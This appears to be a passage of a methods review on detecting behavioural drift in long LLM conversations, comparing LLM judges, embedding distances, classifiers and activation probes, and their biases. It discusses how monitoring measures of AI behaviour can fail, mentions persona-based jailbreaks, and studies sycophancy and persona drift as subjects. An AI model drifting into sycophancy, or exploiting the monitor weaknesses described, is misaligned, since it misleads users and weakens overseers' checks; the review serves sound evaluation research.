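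This bias could easily be mistaken for drift. Suppose a researcher shows a judge an early reply and a late reply from the same transcript, always in that order, and asks which is more sycophantic. If the judge favors the first position as strongly as those four did, it will pick the early reply about 78% of the time even if nothing has changed, and sycophancy will seem to have declined. Showing every pair in both orders removes the false decline. But pairs that get contradictory verdicts then count as ties, as Awuni and colleagues point out, and any real difference between those replies is lost. When more than half the pairs are ties, modest drift would be hard to detect.

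Order also matters when a judge scores many turns in one prompt, which researchers do to save money. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three judges accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency. If a judge scored a transcript's turns in sequence, this tendency would partly hide a real rise in sycophancy, because each flagged turn would make a flag on the next one less likely.

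The standard remedy for order effects is to shuffle the items and average the results. Li and Ding show that this reliably identifies the best item in a pool but can misstate the difference between two groups, such as the early and late turns compared in a study of drift. In their model, a change in the judge's strictness has a large effect on borderline items and almost none on clear ones. Two groups with the same average quality can therefore have different acceptance rates if one contains more borderline items, and collecting more ratings only makes the false difference look more certain. They propose a regression that accounts for earlier ratings, the first position and differences between batches.

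An LLM judge's verdict on an item can depend on which other items share the prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had small open-weight models grade 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. Reassigning the items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers, although overall accuracy barely moved. Somewhat larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. On an easier task, star ratings for reviews, under 4% of decisions changed. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt. Reusing the stored computation for the shared instructions avoids most of the extra computation this requires.

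### Length

Suppose a judge rates sycophancy from 1 to 5 and adds 0.2 points each time the length of a reply doubles. During a long session, the model's replies grow from 200 words to 800 but become no more sycophantic. Since 800 is two doublings of 200, the false drift is

0.2 × log₂(800 / 200) = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points

A length-matched control compares late replies with early ones of about the same length. In the example, the 800-word late replies would score the same as 800-word early ones, and the apparent drift would disappear. But some real drift makes replies longer. If a model becomes more sycophantic and starts adding a paragraph of praise to each answer, matching on length would discard part of that change. It makes sense to report the result with and without matching.

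Another option is to measure the judge's length bias directly. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damages a good reply in a known way, so the original is the right choice by construction and no human labels are needed. One kind of damage pads the reply with repeated sentences. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small judge, chose the padded version in 7.5% of judgments in English and 25% in Hindi. These figures appear to rest on only 40 judgments per language, which would mean 3 mistakes in English and 10 in Hindi.

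Other recent estimates suggest that length bias is fairly small. In the study of scientific claims, the correlation between a sentence's length and its grade ranged from 0.025 to 0.114 across judges. Chen, Chen and colleagues also cite an audit of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues, which found verbosity bias below 0.011 for every judge. The invented judge is therefore probably more biased than most. But repeated sentences are easy to recognize as padding, and long replies full of plausible background may be more misleading. In one case described by Chen, Dong and colleagues, only a few sentences of a 12,000-token answer on computational chemistry addressed the question. Qwen3-Max gave the answer 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

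Checking an LLM judge against human votes may not reveal its biases. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could predict 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. People may also be biased toward longer answers, or the longer answers may really be better, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

*BabelJudge* also extends the method to agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. It damages a good record of an agent's work in nine ways, including inserting a call to a made-up tool and padding the record with redundant steps. KC suggests that judges may prefer longer records and overlook false tool calls, and defines a measure for each, but reports no results for agents. Both possibilities are worth testing before using a judge on long coding sessions, where a preference for longer records could look like steady improvement.

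### Self-preference

Judges often favor replies written by their own model or a related one. This bias is hard to measure because those replies may deserve their high ratings. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own replies with separate reference judgments of their quality. Judges can also underrate their own replies. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers on one benchmark ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings.

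Awuni and colleagues show that differences in answer quality can easily distort measurements of a judge's bias toward its own model family. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen seemed strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, but this was because Qwen wrote better answers and Yi wrote worse ones. They then compared the support each family's answers received from the same-family judge with the support they received from the other three judges. All four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

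A constant preference of this kind mostly cancels out when a researcher compares early and late replies from one model, but it would not if the replies became more or less familiar to the judge. In the same study, judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token they assigned to other text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This result is a correlation, so familiarity may not be the cause. If it is, a model that gradually adopted a user's slang could receive lower scores from a judge in its own family even though its behavior otherwise stayed the same. The risk is more direct when a coding tool switches models partway through a session.

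### Prompt wording and repeated sampling

Small changes to a judge's instructions can shift all of its scores. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a stricter scoring prompt lowered the same judge's scores for summaries by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a researcher tightened the rubric after scoring the early turns, behavior would seem to have changed in the later turns even if it hadn't. Using one prompt throughout prevents this, but a prompt that reveals what the researcher expects to find can still bias the scores, for example by telling the judge to look for drift in "turn 150 of a long conversation."

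Rewording the prompt to correct a bias can backfire. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a judge's agreement with human grading fell from 92% to 89% after researchers instructed it not to reward verbose answers. According to the paper, the judge had begun to treat length as a sign of correctness. The test had only 93 answers, so the drop is about three answers and may be due to chance. *PromptOps* (2026) makes the more general point that a revision that fixes known mistakes can introduce new ones in cases the judge used to get right.

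Averaging repeated runs of a judge reduces random variation, but it can't remove a bias that affects every run. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight LLM judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 100 runs per condition at each of four randomness settings. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a low earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random. This lowered the average score for seven of the eight judges. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over all eight judges, the drop was between 0.21 and 0.27 points at every randomness setting.

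In follow-up tests, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the effect on scores. Misleading earlier labels also influenced yes-or-no-style decisions. On a company's human-labeled data, these labels prevented 48% of the corrections the judge would otherwise have made and changed 10% of its correct judgments to the wrong label it had been shown. A monitoring tool that includes the previous turn's score in each new prompt could therefore repeat an early mistake through the rest of the transcript or detect a real change late.

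Random variation can also create a false trend if the researcher applies a cutoff. Suppose a judge's scores average 3 both early and late, and the researcher flags any score of 4 or more. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 early on, the researcher will flag about 2% of early turns. If late replies are harder to judge and the standard deviation rises to 1, the researcher will flag about 16% of late turns. Averaging five independent runs before applying the cutoff would lower the late figure to about 1%.

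### How much context a judge should see

A judge often needs some of the conversation to interpret a reply, as with the flawed proof. Context may help even when the rubric doesn't mention it. In the study of speech models, removing the transcript from the judge's input lowered its agreement with human grading from 94% to 90%, a difference of only about four answers.

Long inputs can make a weaker judge less accurate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 243 comparisons with inputs from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6's accuracy stayed near 81% throughout. The small judge Kev-4B was about as accurate as the larger ones at 4,000 tokens, scoring 78%, but its accuracy dropped by about 20 points at 8,000 tokens and was 44% at 64,000, though that last figure is based on only nine items. If a researcher gave Kev-4B the full history at every turn, its accuracy could fall from good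 at turn 5 to near chance by turn 150.

Some judges in that study couldn't accept the longest inputs, and Chen, Dong and colleagues had the same problem when they combined long outputs with rubrics and reference answers. In a study of drift, these failures would mostly affect late turns. If researchers silently dropped the failed cases, the remaining late replies would be an unrepresentative sample, so they should report the number of failures for each period.

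Longer material isn't always harder to judge. When Chen, Dong and colleagues grouped outputs by length, judges' accuracy generally fell as length increased on three of the six datasets, but some judges did better with longer texts on creative writing. Reference material helped most when there was a definite answer to check. It raised average accuracy from 55% to 82% when judges assessed whether a long chain of reasoning had reached the right answer, but did little for research reports in realistic document formats.

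A judge's own earlier verdicts can also bias it. *AMEL* (2026) tested judges on the same item either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier evaluations, most of which had the same verdict. The bias did not keep growing with the number of evaluations. If a judge scored a whole transcript in one running conversation, the bias might therefore look like an early shift that persists rather than a gradual change.

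A fixed window is a reasonable compromise. The judge receives the reply, the same number of preceding tokens at every turn, and any facts it needs, such as the latest version of the proof. Input length then no longer depends on turn number. The first few turns have too little history to fill the window, so the comparison should start after them.

### Updates to the judge model

A new version of a judge can score quite differently from the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions on scoring essays. Every version change made the scores harsher or more lenient, with no consistent direction. Agreement with human scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell from 4.5 to 4.6. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral Small 3.1 with 3.2 changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the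 same score.

Within a single transcript, an update to the judge matters only if it happens between the scoring of early and late turns. This is a risk in live monitoring of conversations that last for weeks, because providers may change or retire models without notice (*LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, 2025). Pinning the judge, which means requesting a specific dated version, helps but may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment with the same dated version of GPT-4o. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers attribute this to a silent update, but it is a single case, and a software fault could also produce exactly zero every time. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by running a copy of an open-weight model on their own computer.

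*Who Drifted* proposes detecting changes in a judge by having it repeatedly score a frozen set of human-labeled items. If the scores change, the judge has changed. When the researchers replaced their baseline judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. For long transcripts, the frozen set should include late replies, since a judge update might affect their scores differently.

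### Stable rankings and stable levels

Despite these biases, different judges often reach the same overall conclusion. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen et al., 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks and used a judge to check the emails and notes the agents wrote. It compared GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges against human labels on 400 items. All three judges ranked the agents in the same order as the human labels, and their kappa with those labels was between 0.76 and 0.81.

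This is good evidence for using such judges to choose between agents, but a ranking can stay the same even if every score is wrong. The choice of judge shifted pass rates by up to 2.4 points, and all three judges were more lenient than people. For emails, people passed 49.7% and the judges passed between 50.4% and 52.8%. The agents' overall success rates ranged from 11% to 49%, so errors of a few points would rarely change their order, though the top three were close together. Judges also handled only about a tenth of the benchmark's checks, and fixed rules handled the rest.

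Drift is a change in how often a model shows a behavior, so a stable ranking of models is not enough evidence that a judge can measure it. Suppose three models are sycophantic in 10%, 20% and 30% of turns throughout their conversations. A judge measures the early rates correctly but adds 5 points to each late rate, giving 15%, 25% and 35%. The ranking is correct in both periods, yet all three models appear to drift. The comparison in *WORLDBENCH* was not designed to rule out this kind of error.

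### Matching safeguards to biases

No single safeguard covers all of these biases, and most have a cost:

| Possible cause of false drift | Safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can tell that a reply is late | Remove turn numbers and timestamps | The text may still refer to earlier events |
| Earlier items or scores influence later ones | Score one reply per prompt, without earlier scores | Higher cost |
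| The judge favors the first of two replies | Show each pair in both orders | Contradictory verdicts hide small differences |
| Replies grow longer | Compare replies of similar length | Matching can remove real drift |
| The judge's input grows longer | Give every turn the same amount of context | The judge may miss something relevant |
| The judge favors familiar text | Use judges from several model families | The judges may share a bias |
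| The judge model changes | Pin the version and rescore frozen items | A pinned version may still change |

Shuffling is useful even when the judge scores each reply in a separate prompt. The order then can't affect a verdict directly, but if the judge changes partway through the scoring, shuffling spreads the effect evenly over early and late turns. Shuffling works best if the researcher mixes turns from all the transcripts.

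Judges from several families are more informative if the researcher examines each judge's early-to-late difference instead of taking a majority vote. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the makeup of a panel altered 18.5% of its verdicts. Judges may also apply different definitions of the construct, and a majority vote would hide that disagreement. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, six judges rated whether replies in English were safe. Alpha between them was 0.60 for replies to violent or criminal requests but −0.04 for replies giving regulated advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not be giving it.

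A researcher can also keep a judge's standard steady by putting an already scored example in the prompt, as *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) proposes. That method picks a random example for each request. When measuring drift, using the same example at every turn would be safer, since the anchoring results suggest that different scores in the prompt might shift the verdicts in different directions.

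### Single replies or whole transcripts

Most of these safeguards are designed for a judge that scores replies one at a time. A judge that reads the whole transcript can't be blinded to the order of events, and a transcript that begins with a careful assistant and ends with a careless user may bias it toward reporting drift. Its input is also as long as possible, and its verdicts on different turns are not independent. If it gives only one verdict per transcript, the results don't show when the change happened.

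Whole transcripts contain information that single replies lack. From a whole transcript, a judge can detect that the user never repaired step 2 of a proof, or that the model has dropped an objection it raised three times before. Kotalawala and colleagues report high agreement between judges and annotators, which suggests that judges can follow requested changes of tone across a short conversation, but this is little evidence about gradual drift over 150 turns.

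The two approaches work well together. A judge can read whole transcripts to find passages where the model's behavior may have changed, and a judge that doesn't know where in the transcript they occur can then score replies from those passages. The second step also needs randomly chosen replies from the same periods. Otherwise, the scores would confirm drift mainly because the first step selected passages that looked like it.

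## Embedding distances and classifiers compared with other measures

Embedding measures avoid several problems with LLM judges. They need no rubric, a reply's score doesn't depend on which other replies are in the prompt, and a researcher can use the same copy of the encoder (the model that turns text into an embedding) for years. But an embedding reflects a text's topic, wording, style and length as well as the behavior under study, and some scoring methods separate the behavior from the rest much better than others.

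### Four ways to score a vector

The simplest method is the distance from a starting reply. If e₀ is the embedding of an early reply and e is the embedding of a later one,

distance = 1 − cos(e, e₀)

where cos is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both vectors' lengths.

The second method compares the reply with example texts, some showing the behavior and some showing its opposite:

score = average cos(e, nearest examples) − average cos(e, nearest counterexamples)

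The third is a classifier trained on labeled replies, with weights w and a constant b that define its boundary. In logistic regression, a common version,

probability of the behavior = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

The fourth method uses the model's own activations, which are the numbers its network computes while writing the reply. If h is the average activation over a reply and v is a direction associated with the behavior,

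projection = (h · v) / |v|

Only this last method needs access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can use it on open-weight models but not on models available only through a company's service. The other three methods need only the transcript.

### How a change of topic outweighs a change of behavior

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers and, unlike in a real embedding, each number had its own meaning. The first is how much the reply concerns mathematics, the second is how much it concerns physics, and the third is 1 if the reply disputes the user's claim and −1 if it accepts it. A conversation starts with a reply that disputes a mathematical claim, and the embedding of that reply is (3, 0, 1).

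| Later reply | Embedding | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, disputes the claim | (3, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Mathematics, accepts the claim | (3, 0, −1) | 0.2 |
| Physics, disputes the claim | (0, 3, 1) | 0.9 |
| Physics, accepts the claim | (0, 3, −1) | 1.1 |

Each vector has a length of √10, so the cosine is the dot product divided by 10. For the second row it is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, which gives a distance of 0.2. The change of topic moves the score 4.5 times as far as the reversal in behavior, so a model that kept correcting its user on a new topic would seem to have drifted much more than one that gave in on the original topic.

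Subtracting each topic's average embedding, as Ko and Geiping do, reduces this problem. If the averages here are (3, 0, 0) for mathematics and (0, 3, 0) for physics, subtracting them leaves only the third number. The distance is then 0 between two replies that dispute a claim and 2 between one that disputes and one that accepts. But the topics have these averages only if each has as many disputing replies as accepting ones. If every physics reply accepts the claim, the physics average is (0, 3, −1), and subtracting it erases the drift.

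Embedding distances also depend on whether replies are compared before or after averaging. Ko and Geiping measured the distance between two models' final replies when the models debated each other and when each debated a copy of itself. The distance was 23.6% smaller on average in the debates between different models when they compared replies topic by topic, but 44.0% smaller when they first averaged the embeddings over topics. The two calculations also gave different answers about which model had pulled the other further in 7 of 17 pairs.

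Plots can mislead in a similar way, because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. By the last turn, the variance among Gemini Flash's replies on different topics had fallen to 0.6 times its initial value in the full embeddings but risen to 5.7 times in the two-dimensional version.

### Negation, length and the choice of encoder

The three-number example makes cosine distance look more sensitive than it may be in practice, because real embeddings may change very little when meaning is reversed. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one stating that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98, so by this measure the contradictory sentences are closer than the compatible ones.

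Small changes are also harder to detect in longer texts. *ALEE* (2026) tests how well embedding models register a change to the meaning of a single sentence. On one of its two data sets, average performance was 9.4% lower for texts of several sentences than for single sentences, and 15.4% lower for paragraphs. On the other, it fell by 16.0% from sentences to paragraphs. If a model gives in to the user in one sentence of a long reply, the embedding might therefore change very little.

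Text length alone can also create an apparent trend. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examines research on whether people's writing has become more alike since they began using language models. It cites evidence that longer texts have more similar embeddings, and it analyzes a case in which known properties of embeddings produced an apparent change over time. If a model's replies grow longer during a session, they could likewise seem to become more repetitive.

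Researchers disagree about how direct this effect is. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes it to pooling, which combines the vectors for all parts of a text into one, and to changes of subject within the text. When the researchers lengthened texts by joining random sentences, the embeddings crowded together much more than when the added text followed smoothly. By this account, a long reply that covers five subjects is a bigger problem than an equally long reply about one.

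*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) compared paragraphs with paraphrases of different lengths and reports no length effect large enough to matter. Correlations between length and individual embedding dimensions centered on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of only about 0.015 with 4,410 independent examples, so some dimensions probably did vary with length, even if many of the examples were related. Paraphrases also keep the subject constant, so the result is weak evidence about replies that grow longer by covering more material.

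Distances from different encoders are not directly comparable. Some encoders place nearly all texts in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to check whether cosine is reliable with a given encoder. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites another bias, in which cosine understates the similarity of very common words.

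A distance of 0.1 could be large with one encoder and trivial with another. To give it a scale, a researcher can have the model answer the same early message several times and measure the distances between those answers, which shows how much distance arises by chance. Measuring the distances between replies from unrelated conversations then shows how far apart two replies with nothing in common would be. Rerunning the analysis with a second encoder also helps. When Ko and Geiping did this, the overall pattern held, but for one pair of models the gap between final replies widened by 13% instead of 1%.

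### Distances set beside human labels

The fixed probes in *SPASM* remove most of the topic problem. One model played a client with an invented persona, and another model replied. The three probes were questions about the client's values, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. The researchers asked them in a separate copy of the conversation so that the answers could not influence what followed.

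They were testing a fix for echoing, in which the client slips into its partner's role and, for example, starts giving advice. The fix was to label each earlier message as the model's own or its partner's. It reduced the average embedding distance by only 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and question, and one of the nine reductions was not statistically significant. The change in human labels was far larger:

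| Model playing both roles | Echoing before the fix, human labels | Echoing after, human labels | Echoing after, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 0% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen-Plus | 19% | 0% | 7.2% |

The fix eliminated a failure that had affected up to four-fifths of conversations, but someone who saw only the distances would conclude that it had helped only a little. One reason may be that the questions were about the client's values and motives, which a client can still describe much as before after it has started giving advice. A fixed question controls for topic, but the researcher has to choose one whose answer would change if the behavior did.

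In a sample of conversations from before the fix, human labels confirmed echoing in 97% of those the judge flagged. After the fix, all of the judge's flags were false alarms. The published figures imply that about 86% of the pre-fix sample contained echoing, so few conversations in it could have produced a false alarm.

### Divergence from a reference model

*Drift No More?* uses three measures at once. The researchers had small open-weight models play customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and compared them with GPT-4.1 in the same role. The main measure was KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word:

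divergence = sum over words of q × log(q / p)

Here q is the tested model's probability for a word and p is GPT-4.1's. The other two measures were the embedding similarity between the two models' replies and a judge's rating of how well the reply fit the customer's profile and goal. In some runs, the researchers reminded the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7. The table gives averages without and with reminders:

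| Model | KL divergence | Embedding similarity | Judge score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | 0.573 → 0.556 | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | 0.538 → 0.532 | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | 0.506 → 0.516 | 2.69 → 3.42 |

The judge and the divergence both indicate that reminders helped all three models. Embedding similarity fell slightly for two of them, but the changes are small enough to be noise. Similarity alone would have suggested that the reminders didn't help.

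The divergence between the tested model and GPT-4.1 leveled off, but this does not by itself show that the tested model's behavior was stable. Both models received the same growing conversation, and if they changed in the same way, the divergence between them would stay flat.

The researchers also argue that something pulls the models back toward a stable level. In an eight-turn rewriting task, they regressed each change in divergence on the current divergence and found slopes between −0.96 and −2.44, meaning that high values tended to be followed by falls. However, values that varied randomly around a fixed level would give a slope of about −1 even if nothing pulled them back. A slow upward trend with the same amount of noise would give nearly the same slope, so the regression can't rule out gradual drift.

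### When the words repeat but the distance stays flat

In Ko and Geiping's debates, the models' vocabulary narrowed as the conversation went on, and consecutive replies shared more of their wording. On ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, scores for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models leveled off at about 0.67 to 0.85, while scores for Grok and Claude rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2. But the embedding similarity between a model's consecutive replies stayed flat or fell.

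Ko and Geiping conclude that the models reused words while continuing to express different content. That may be right, but consecutive replies in a debate on one topic probably have similar embeddings from the start, which leaves little room for similarity to increase. Some of the transcripts they print also fit this explanation poorly. In a debate about school uniforms, two models ended up exchanging nearly identical compliments.

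An LLM judge's scores changed a lot over the same debates. Between the first and last few turns, the average score for agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and the average for hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10. These scores are not corrected for judge error, but they at least indicate changes in specific behaviors that a flat similarity curve would not have shown.

### Similarity to example texts

Comparing replies with examples of a behavior can show whether they are moving toward or away from it, but the results depend heavily on how the examples are worded. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that warns coding agents about drift by comparing text with examples of good and bad practice. In the first version, the examples were maxims such as "verify before claiming done". On 100 invented test prompts, half of them showing bad practice, the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing.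 When Wang rewrote the maxims as first-person descriptions of specific actions and changed nothing else, the AUROC rose to 0.79.

The maxims failed because their grammar differed from that of the prompts, which affected cosine similarity. Cosine similarity could also change within a transcript if a model switched from full sentences to bullet points, even if its behavior stayed the same.

For comparison, keyword matching gave an AUROC of 0.62, and an embedding model with a generic list of bad practices gave 0.75. The final version reached 0.92, but only after Wang added examples based on the test prompts it got wrong. The paper's abstract reports 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but in the section describing that test, the results are still to come.

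The tool embeds only the user's prompts, not the model's replies, and this is its biggest limitation as a measure of drift. If a user asks the agent to put a password directly in the code, the tool may raise an alarm whether the agent complies or refuses. It can detect that the user has started making risky requests, but a change in the model's behavior would not affect the score.

A related method uses single words as examples. Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, scored posts from a Chinese fitness app. They chose words for the two ends of each scale, such as "energy" and "fatigue" for physical state, and averaged the word embeddings at each end. They then projected each post onto the line between the two averages:

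axis = (average of high words − average of low words) / length of that difference

score = average embedding of the words in the post · axis

They also scored the posts with a dictionary that counted the same words, so the two methods differed only in how they used the word list. The dictionary's scores for how specific a person's goals were had a correlation of 0.733 with human ratings, compared with 0.895 for the embedding scores. For physical state, the correlations were 0.161 and 0.850.

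Much of that gap comes from posts in which the dictionary found nothing. Only 9.7% of the posts about physical state contained a listed word. The reported significance level implies that the correlation covers all 536 posts, most of which would have had the same score of zero. The embedding method can also use words close in meaning to the listed ones, which would help detect refusals that phrase lists miss because a model declines in unusual language.

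But the method averages the words and ignores their order, so it would handle negation about as badly as a word count. The scales also overlap heavily. Scores for past success correlated 0.96 with scores for encouragement from others and 0.83 with scores for commitment to a goal. Some overlap is expected because successful people may well be more committed. But each scale contrasts mostly pleasant words with mostly unpleasant ones, so all of them may partly measure how positive a post is. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, such high correlations between different traits are a sign that the scales may not measure them separately. A sycophancy scale built from words like "brilliant" and "wrong" could have the same flaw.

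### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* looks for drift inside the model. The researchers had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. They recorded the activations in a middle layer and averaged them for each role, leaving out answers in which a judge found that the model had not taken on the role. They also recorded the activations when the model answered as itself. The axis is the difference between the two:

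Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across roles

A high projection means the model's internal state resembles its usual one, and a low projection means it looks more like role-play. The researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Projections fell furthest in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. They fell slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the normal range.

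The difference seems to come mainly from what the users wrote. A regression on embeddings of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the projection moved from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept projections high, and coding conversations consist mostly of requests of this kind. Personal disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience lowered projections.

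If the latest message matters this much, some of the fall may be an immediate response to increasingly emotional messages rather than drift that built up over the conversation. A user who went from discussing grief to asking about a spreadsheet might bring the projection most of the way back. The simulated users' messages also depended on the model's replies, so the study can't fully separate immediate responses from accumulated drift. A researcher could separate them by sending the same message early and late in a conversation. Changes in topic can therefore confound internal measurements as well.

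There is better evidence that the axis matters for behavior. The researchers had a model play a role, then made a harmful request. Lower projections on the first reply went with more harmful second replies (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). Preventing projections from falling below a typical level cut harmful replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of ability. The jailbreaks worked by assigning the model a persona, so the result may not extend to other kinds. *ContextEcho* also steers models along this axis in long coding sessions.

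Much like an embedding distance, a low projection on this axis shows that the model has moved away from its usual character but doesn't identify a particular behavior. A model playing an angel was about as far from the default assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. To track sycophancy, a researcher would need a direction computed from sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies.

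### When a classifier can identify what changed

A trained classifier can identify a behavior if its training examples separate that behavior from everything else that changes. Suppose a researcher labels one transcript in which the early replies dispute claims about mathematics and the late replies accept claims about physics. In the three-number example, subtracting the average early reply from the average late one gives the direction (−3, 3, −2). Each reply's score is its dot product with that direction, and a positive score means sycophantic:

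| Reply | In the training set? | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, disputes the claim | Yes | −11 | Not sycophantic |
| Physics, accepts the claim | Yes | 11 | Sycophantic |
| Mathematics, accepts the claim | No | −7 | Not sycophantic |
| Physics, disputes the claim | No | 7 | Sycophantic |

The classifier labels both kinds of training example correctly and both new kinds incorrectly, because it has mostly learned to recognize physics. If the training set contained all four kinds of reply in equal numbers, the direction would be (0, 0, −2) and the classifier would label every reply correctly.

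To expose the problem, the researcher needs to test on transcripts and topics not used for training, including late replies that dispute the user's claim and early replies that accept it. If such replies are rare, people can write them by editing real ones. Testing on turns picked at random from a training transcript would not expose the problem, because those turns have the same link between topic and behavior as the training turns.

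Embeddings can match texts accurately because the texts share a subject. In *SPASM*, the conversation closest to a given one by embedding came from the same persona 50% to 99% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 2% by chance. The embeddings therefore contain a lot of information about the persona, but much of the matching may have been by subject, because each persona had its own problem to discuss, such as debt or a breakup.

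A classifier can't identify some behaviors, such as agreeing with the flawed proof, from the reply alone, however good its training set is. It would need the user's claim and some way of checking it, and an embedding of a whole proof is unlikely to show whether one step is valid. An LLM judge that has the proof is better suited to this. For behaviors visible in the reply itself, such as praise, refusal or apology, a classifier can work well and costs much less to run on thousands of turns. WildGuard, for example, recognizes refusals. A judge needs testing on new kinds of text too, as the false alarms in *SPASM* show.

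An embedding distance needs no training and can detect changes that nobody thought to label, so it is useful for choosing passages to read. If the question is fixed, or the replies are matched for topic and length, a rise in distance beyond the chance level is good evidence that the model's answers have changed. Otherwise, the rise may only mean that the user has changed the subject.

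## Controlled experiments on long sessions and induced changes

In a finished transcript, the user's questions change along with the model's behavior, and a classifier can't fully separate the two. An experiment can hold the questions fixed. *ContextEcho* asked models the same questions after a real coding session and after irrelevant text of the same length. Kaplan changed the models by known amounts, so that there was a real change for the scorers to detect.

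### Probing copies of a session

The 57 sessions in *ContextEcho* came from 29 people, who donated records of their ordinary work with the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI. The most detailed experiments use a single Claude Code session of 1,242 turns, or 9,643 steps, counting each user or assistant message as a step. The tool compacted the conversation six times during that session, each time replacing earlier messages with a summary.

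Asking the model about its favorite book in the middle of a job could affect how it does the rest. The researchers therefore copied the session up to a chosen step, added a probe question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. This left the original unchanged, so they could test many points in the session without one answer affecting the next.

They could also give the copy to a model that had not taken part in the session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replies in the main session, so a test of GPT-5 shows how GPT-5 continues another model's session. A session of its own might have affected GPT-5 differently.

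The main results use five of the 25 probes, all about coding, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" An LLM judge, Sonnet 4.6, sees only the question and the answer and gives a score from 0 to 3. An answer that opens with "I don't have personal preferences" can score 3, while one that picks Python because "the feedback loop is instant" scores 0. The score therefore measures only how far the model talks about itself as an assistant without tastes or experiences, and the researchers warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

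### The drift gap

The main measure compares the two contexts at the same point in the session:

drift gap = average over probes of (mean score after filler − mean score after the session)

The filler is irrelevant text of the same length as the session text, so a positive gap means that the model hedges less after the session than length alone would explain. The table shows Sonnet 4.5's average scores late in the main session, with ten answers to each question:

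| Question about | After filler | After the session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite programming language | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Ever having debugged a frustrating problem | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| The most beautiful kind of code | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Getting tired of helping with bugs | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| What it would redesign in itself | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

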